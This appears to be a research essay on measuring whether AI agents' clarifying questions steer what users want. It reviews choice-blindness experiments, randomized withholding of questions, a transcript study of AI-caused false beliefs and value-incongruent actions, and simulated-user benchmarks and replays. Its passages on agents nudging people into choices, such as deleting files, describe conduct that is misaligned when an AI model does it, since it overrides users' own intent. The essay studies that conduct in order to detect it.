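The same group later found similar effects among shoppers who tasted jam and tea, and among people who filled in a survey about moral issues. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had decided. With that help, people noticed 80% of the swaps. Careful questioning may therefore give people better access to how they made a choice, but few users would accept such an interview for a decision as minor as one about a folder.

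The comparison with clarifying questions is inexact because Johansson and colleagues misled people about what they had chosen, whereas an agent that suggests deletion influences what they choose. Little was at stake in the experiments, and the faces in a pair could be about equally attractive. People would surely be more likely to notice if they asked an agent to archive their interview notes and it deleted them. But the experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice with reasons that played no part in it. When someone says, "Yes, I wanted those drafts gone, they were cluttering the folder", they may have thought of that reason only after the agent suggested deletion.

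Asking people in both groups whether they endorse their instruction shows how much endorsement reveals about what they wanted beforehand. If 90% endorse the instruction they gave after either suggestion, then 58.5% of people would ask for deletion and endorse it after a suggestion to delete (90% of 65%), while 54% would ask for archiving and endorse it after a suggestion to archive (90% of 60%). Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both figures apply to the whole population. They add up to 112.5%, so at least 12.5% of people would endorse opposite instructions depending on what the agent suggested, and their endorsement can't show that they wanted either option all along.

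### What would be enough?

One reply to the objection is that a stable answer is enough. If a person would say "archive" when asked in several fair ways, it hardly matters whether they formed the wish a year ago or ten seconds ago. This seems to answer the worry about steering, and it's the only reply researchers can test without knowing anything about the person's earlier state of mind.

Whether a preference is stable depends on which ways of asking count as fair. Choosing between two bets and pricing them are both fair, but many gamblers would choose one bet and put a higher price on the other, so they would have no stable preference. A researcher who required consistent answers to every reasonable question might find hardly any stable preferences about unfamiliar things, while one who tested only two similar wordings might find them everywhere. A stability test also doesn't determine what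 an agent should do for people whose answers change.

A person's informed endorsement of an instruction can't show that the agent left the outcome open, because a person can endorse either of two opposite results. Others might still say endorsement is enough, since people often come to want something after learning about it and would be right to resent an agent that ignored the new wish. A hiker who learns about tread depth may start to care about it, and nobody would call that manipulation. Endorsement works better as a veto, so if someone has the facts and disowns the instruction, the agent shouldn't carry it out, however stable the answer was.

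The most convincing reply is that intent can be more or less settled. Ariely and colleagues suggest that consumers start with a range of acceptable prices for a product. Someone whose range for a bottle of wine is $5 to $30 will refuse to pay $40 whatever number they have just seen, but that number may affect whether they accept $25. Intentions about the drafts could work in the same way. The more settled a person's intent, the stronger the suggestion an agent would need to change their answer. In the earlier example, 5% of people would follow even a faint suggestion, another 20% would follow only a strong one, and 75% would follow neither.

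This replaces an unanswerable question about what was in someone's mind with a measurable one, but it has limits. There is no common scale for the strength of suggestions, so a person who resists a pre-ticked box may still give in to a friendly explanation. People may also be unsure about more than amounts. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* points to evidence that, at least in some situations, people don't reliably know whether even a familiar activity is pleasant. For them, the range would include both wanting something and wanting to avoid it.

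A scale also doesn't determine how settled an intent must be before an agent acts on it. That should depend on what happens if the intent turns out to be fleeting. An answer that a faint suggestion could have reversed is a poor basis for deleting the drafts, but it's good enough for archiving them, because the person can form a firmer view later and still have every file.

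## Can conversation logs or simulated users replace experiments with people?

Neither conversation logs nor simulated users can replace experiments with people, although both can help researchers decide which experiments to run. Logs show what real people asked for, but not what the same people would have asked for if the agent had worded its question differently. A simulated user, played by a language model, can answer both versions of a question, but there is little evidence that its answers shift the way people's do.

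### When the agent decides whom to ask

Agents tend to ask when a request is unclear, so the people they question already differ from the people they don't. Suppose 1,000 people each have a folder with old drafts in it. Half of them write "clear out the project folder", and 70% of them want the drafts deleted. The other half write "tidy the project folder", and 30% of them want the drafts deleted. The agent treats "tidy" as vaguer, so it questions 80% of the people who write that and 20% of the others. Suppose also that the question influences nobody, and that everyone the agent doesn't ask corrects it if it guesses wrong.

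| Opening request | Deletion among people the agent asked | Deletion among people it didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear out the project folder" | 70 of 100 | 280 of 400 |
| "Tidy the project folder" | 120 of 400 | 30 of 100 |
| Everyone | 190 of 500 (38%) | 310 of 500 (62%) |

Anyone who read only the bottom row would conclude that asking lowers deletion by 24 percentage points, when it does nothing at all.

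Comparing people who made the same request removes the false effect, since each of the upper rows has the same rate in both columns. But this works only if the researchers account for everything that led the agent to ask. An agent might ask because it noticed interview notes among the drafts, and people who keep interview notes may already be more inclined to archive.

Developers have an unusual advantage here because whatever made the agent ask came either from its input or from chance in how the model generates text. A developer with the full input could run the same model on it a hundred times and count how often it asks. They could then take conversations in which a question was equally likely and compare those where the agent asked with those where it didn't. However, the agent may nearly always ask in some situations and never in others, which leaves nothing to compare. The developer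 may also no longer have the full input or the same version of the model.

It's safer to choose at random who sees the question. Each time the agent decides to ask, the software could either show the question or have the agent proceed on its best guess, with equal probability. In the example, the agent chose to question 500 people, of whom 38% want deletion. If the software withheld the question from a random half of them, about 38% of each half would end up with deletion, and the false effect would disappear. The random choice has to come after the agent decides to ask, so the result applies only to people the agent would have questioned. Those are the people a developer wants to know about.

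The software doesn't have to withhold half of all questions. If it withheld one in twenty, a developer could detect a shift from 45% to 55% with about 4,100 intended questions, and the software would withhold only about 200 of them. A popular product could collect 4,100 quickly.

Withholding questions can do harm, though, because some of those 200 people will get work based on a wrong guess. That may be tolerable if the agent archives the drafts, but not if it deletes them. If developers withheld questions only where the agent's guess is easy to reverse, they would learn nothing about the riskier cases. As with a silent comparison group, the result also depends on what the agent does by default and on how many people bother to correct it.

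Randomly varying how questions are presented avoids most of this. Everyone still gets a question, and chance decides which option comes first or which one the agent suggests. Claude's multiple-choice questions would suit this test because the software that displays them could presumably shuffle the options without involving the model. The test would measure only the framing effect, but in people who could lose their own files. Each person should get the same kind of wording throughout, because an earlier question may influence later instructions.

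### Looking for influence in transcripts

Without random assignment, researchers can still search conversations for signs that an AI system influenced someone. In the largest attempt, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of harm: false beliefs, value judgments that aren't authentically the person's own, and actions that don't fit their values.

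They mostly measured the potential for these harms, because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are. For example, a person who has the AI write every message to a partner may or may not end up sending things they don't mean. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that a harm had actually occurred. They found them for false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and for actions in 0.018% (roughly 270), but found none for value judgments.

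The second set of figures depends on a strict rule. For actions and value judgments, the classifier must find explicit evidence that the person acted or changed their values "because of something the AI said or did in this conversation". Someone who says they sent the email the AI wrote and that it backfired meets this requirement, but someone who regrets a terrible decision last week without mentioning the AI doesn't. If the link is unclear, the classifier must answer "unknown" or "no". The person must also express regret or something like it. The rule for false beliefs is worded differently but also requires evidence in the transcript that the AI's false or misleading information changed what the person believes.

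This prevents the classifier from attributing every change of mind to the AI, but it also limits the search to influence that people notice and mention. Suppose a suggestion to delete changes the instructions of 25% of people, and one in a thousand of those people later blames the agent in the same conversation. The transcripts would then show influence in only 0.025% of cases.

Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably lower bounds, partly because people may regret something later and never return to say so. They examined each conversation on its own, so they couldn't have linked a complaint on Thursday to a suggestion on Monday. Other errors could inflate the rates. A person may blame the AI for a message they would have sent anyway, and the choice blindness experiments suggest that people can be sincerely wrong about why they did something.

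The method would probably miss the old drafts altogether. Its first step discards conversations that are clearly just technical work, and its classifier doesn't count delegating low-stakes or technical tasks as a potential harm. These exclusions suit a study of people's values and relationships, but much of the work people delegate to agents is low-stakes or technical.

User ratings don't solve this problem. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share of positive ratings was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and for those in which people had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were lower than average where people had acted against their own values, but the signs of this often include regret, so low ratings are expected. Sharma and colleagues note that they have no data on how the same people would have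 rated a different reply.

### Users whose intent is fixed in advance

Most clarification benchmarks use simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took some of their test cases from a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each paired with several possible intents. One of these serves as the true intent. A language model is given that intent in its prompt and plays the user, answering questions from the assistant and, in some tests, accepting or correcting the assistant's work. The assistant doesn't see the intent, and its score depends on how closely its final answer matches the right answer for that intent.

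For the drafts, the hidden intent might be "archive them". If the agent suggests deletion, the simulated user should ask to archive them instead, and the agent can still get full marks. If the simulated user agrees to deletion, the agent deletes the drafts and the benchmark records a failure. The benchmark can therefore penalize an agent for misleading the simulated user, but it can't record an induced intent, because the intent is written in the prompt and the conversation can't change it. The simulated shoppers in Saracay and colleagues' work have the same limitation, although they become aware of their preferences only gradually.

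Benchmark developers even treat departures from the script as defects. *LexPilot* (2026) tests how well language models interact with laypeople seeking advice on Chinese civil cases. Legal experts agreed in advance on what the simulated client could disclose, then checked its replies for unauthorized facts, unsupported assertions and contradictions. These checks make sense for testing whether a model can draw out the facts of a case, but researchers studying influence need to find the wishes that appear only after a question.

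The experts also tested the simulated client after removing a fact from its knowledge. In 94.4% of the eligible pairs, it answered adequately when it had the fact and expressed uncertainty when it didn't. This shows that a simulator can express uncertainty about a missing fact, but not that it can play someone who knows all the facts about the drafts and hasn't decided what to do with them.

Giving a simulated user a fixed intent can also make acting without asking look safer than it is. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking often brought no benefit over acting at once and waiting for a correction when the simulated user could correct the assistant's work. But a simulated user with the true intent in its prompt is well placed to notice a mistake. Zheng and colleagues' participants often failed to point out the planted faults, and relying on users like them for corrections would leave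 more mistakes in place.

These assumptions can affect how agents behave. *Asking What Matters* describes CLARITI, a small model that asks clarifying questions about software tasks. Its training rewards questions about task-relevant information that users can realistically provide, and the researchers used simulated users to find out which questions get useful answers. CLARITI resolved as many underspecified software issues as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. But if simulated users answer some wordings more readily than people do, such training could teach an agent to favor wordings that work less well with people.

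### Do simulated users react as people do?

In their experiment with GPT-4, Li and colleagues also tested whether simulated users could replace participants. They had GPT-4 answer questions as a series of invented personas. For questions about online articles, a persona was a short biography, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons and learns languages. For questions about stealing bread, it was a moral outlook such as Kantianism. For questions about email addresses, it was the exact rule for a valid address.

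The questioning methods that worked better with personas generally also worked better with people on the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not on the task about stealing bread. Li and colleagues suggest that a single prompt may not capture the subtleties of human moral reasoning, and conclude that personas can't yet replace human participants.

Even the two successes provide little evidence about influence. The comparison covered only a few methods for each subject and measured how well each method uncovered preferences, not whether it changed them. The email personas had the correct rule from the start, so they couldn't have moved away from their first statement of it, as one participant did.

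More recent studies have found that simulated users differ from people in tone and in how much they reveal. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. The paper concludes that simulators give agents an "easy mode". *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, about twice as often as people.

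A simulator can be wrong about how often people choose an option and still be right about how much a question shifts their choices. Suppose 40% of people delete their drafts when the agent suggests archiving them, and 65% do when it suggests deleting them. A simulator that gives 60% and 85% is 20 points too high both times but gets the 25-point shift right. One that gives 52% and 53% matches people's average across the two suggestions but shows a shift of only 1 point.

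Direct comparisons of how people and simulators answer leading questions seem to be lacking. The nearest evidence comes from Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, who studied WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had language models write the user's next message. One of those models, GPT-6.1 Sol, also judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back against the assistant:

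| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |

(The Claude models wrote messages for only about 200 conversations. Real users' rates in the samples for the last three models were within about one point of those in the top row.)

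Luna pushed back just as often when the assistant agreed with the user as when it disagreed. The Claude models came closer to the difference found among people, but pushed back more than twice as often overall. A developer who chose a simulator by how realistic its overall amount of pushback was would prefer Luna to either Claude model, even though Luna didn't react to the assistant's stance.

Luna seemed to react mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a language model judged incorrect, Luna objected 58% of the time, while people objected 12% of the time. In one conversation, the user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. A simulator like this might reject a suggestion to delete the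 drafts because deletion seems unwise, even though a hurried person would say yes.

Huang tried to fix this in two ways. Showing Luna real users' replies from similar conversations brought its amount of pushback closer to people's, but it still pushed back about equally after challenges and endorsements. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, produced a difference of about 12 points between the two, close to the 10 points for people in that sample. But this prompt named the reaction Huang was trying to measure, so Luna may just have followed instructions. Researchers who want to know how many people follow a suggestion would face the same problem, because if they told a simulator to be easily swayed, the results would reflect their own guess about how easily people are swayed.

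The finding about Luna needs some caution because the assistant's stance wasn't randomly assigned, so it may have challenged people about different things from those it agreed with them on. Luna also often responded to a challenge by claiming that the assistant had misread its request. Counting all these replies as pushback would remove the difference between Luna and people, and would make it uncertain whether the Claude models react more to the assistant's stance than Luna does. Huang also cites an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which real participants and their simulated counterparts responded in similar ways. Simulators may therefore work for some purposes, but researchers have to test each one on the kind of influence they want to study.

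### Intents that change on schedule

Some benchmarks do let the user's intent change during the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) takes an ordinary test problem as what the user finally wants, then works backward to create earlier versions of the request. The simulated user may reveal a detail late (being vegan), revise one (moving the restaurant search from New York to Brooklyn), or switch tasks (from finding a restaurant to booking a table). Because the conversation always ends with the original problem, the original answer key still works.

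Models did worse under these conditions. After six such changes, the accuracy of GPT 5.5, since superseded, fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on math problems and from 86% to 80% on software problems. This matters for measuring influence because researchers may infer people's instructions from what the agent does. If someone asks an agent to delete drafts, then to archive them instead, and the agent deletes them anyway, it could appear to have steered the person when it had only lost track of the instructions.

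The benchmark can't detect steering, because the researchers schedule every change before the conversation begins. The user will move the search to Brooklyn whether the agent has praised Brooklyn, warned against it or never mentioned it. In one version, a language model rephrases the user's messages to fit the agent's last reply, but their content stays the same. To simulate an agent that changes what people want, Tack and colleagues would have to make the user's intent depend on what the agent writes. They would then need a rule for how strongly each wording influences people, which is what experiments on clarification are meant to measure.

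### Replaying a conversation with one message changed

Counterfactual replay comes closer to an experiment. Researchers make two copies of a conversation up to a certain point, change one message in one copy, and let language models continue both. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* to study how chatbots respond to people with mental health problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play users with conditions such as depression or psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. A language model then scored the chatbots' replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

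In about 500 conversations, the researchers found the first chatbot reply that scored at least 7 and ran two tests. In the first, they rewrote the user's preceding message more calmly and had the chatbot reply again. For comparison, they also had it reply again to the original message, because they had chosen replies with high scores and a new reply would tend to score lower even if the message stayed the same. The calmer message made the chatbot's reply less concerning.

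In the second test, the researchers replaced the chatbot's worrying reply with a safer one and let both the simulated user and the chatbot continue. The chatbot's later replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the unchanged copy of the conversation, and the difference showed no clear sign of fading over five turns. The researchers scored only the chatbot's behavior, so they didn't measure whether the safer reply changed what the simulated user wanted.

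Replaying simulated conversations could also measure how much a suggestion shifts each user's answers. Researchers could save a conversation just before the agent asks about the drafts, then continue it 200 times with a suggestion to delete them and 200 times with a suggestion to archive them. If the simulated user asks for deletion in 130 of the first set and 80 of the second, the choice of suggestion shifts its answers by 25 percentage points. Repeating this for many simulated users would show more directly than experiments with people which users the suggestion moves and in which direction, even if the shifts cancel out on average.

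Comparing simulated conversations that differ only in the agent's suggestion would be a proper experiment on the simulator. The results would apply to people only if people respond to suggestions in the same way. Starting from a real conversation doesn't solve this problem, because the real person wrote only the messages before the agent's question. A language model still has to write the answer, which is what the researchers want to study.

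Realistic messages don't show that simulated users respond to suggestions as people would. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate how believable their simulated users' messages were, and the ratings averaged 4.15 out of 5. But a message can sound human even if few people would have sent it after that suggestion. The simulated users were also instructed to provoke unsafe replies, so they probably kept pressing where many people would have dropped the subject. The researchers say the simulated users are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients".

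Replay is more reliable for studying the chatbot than for studying the user. The audit tested the same models that developers offer to the public, although without the extra instructions and safeguards that their products may add. Researchers could similarly replay a conversation involving the drafts and change only the user's opening request, to see whether the agent suggests deletion more often when the user sounds hurried. The result would be evidence about the agent's behavior even though the user is artificial.

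Before using replay in place of people's answers, researchers would have to compare it with an experiment that randomly assigns suggestions to real people. If a simulator correctly predicted the shift for twenty unseen pairs of wordings, it might be reasonable to use it to pick the most promising of a hundred more. Those would still need testing on people, because a simulator that correctly predicts the effect of changing the order of two options may be wrong about the effect of adding a friendly explanation. Researchers should also test a random sample of the ones it didn't pick, in case it wrongly rated some as harmless.
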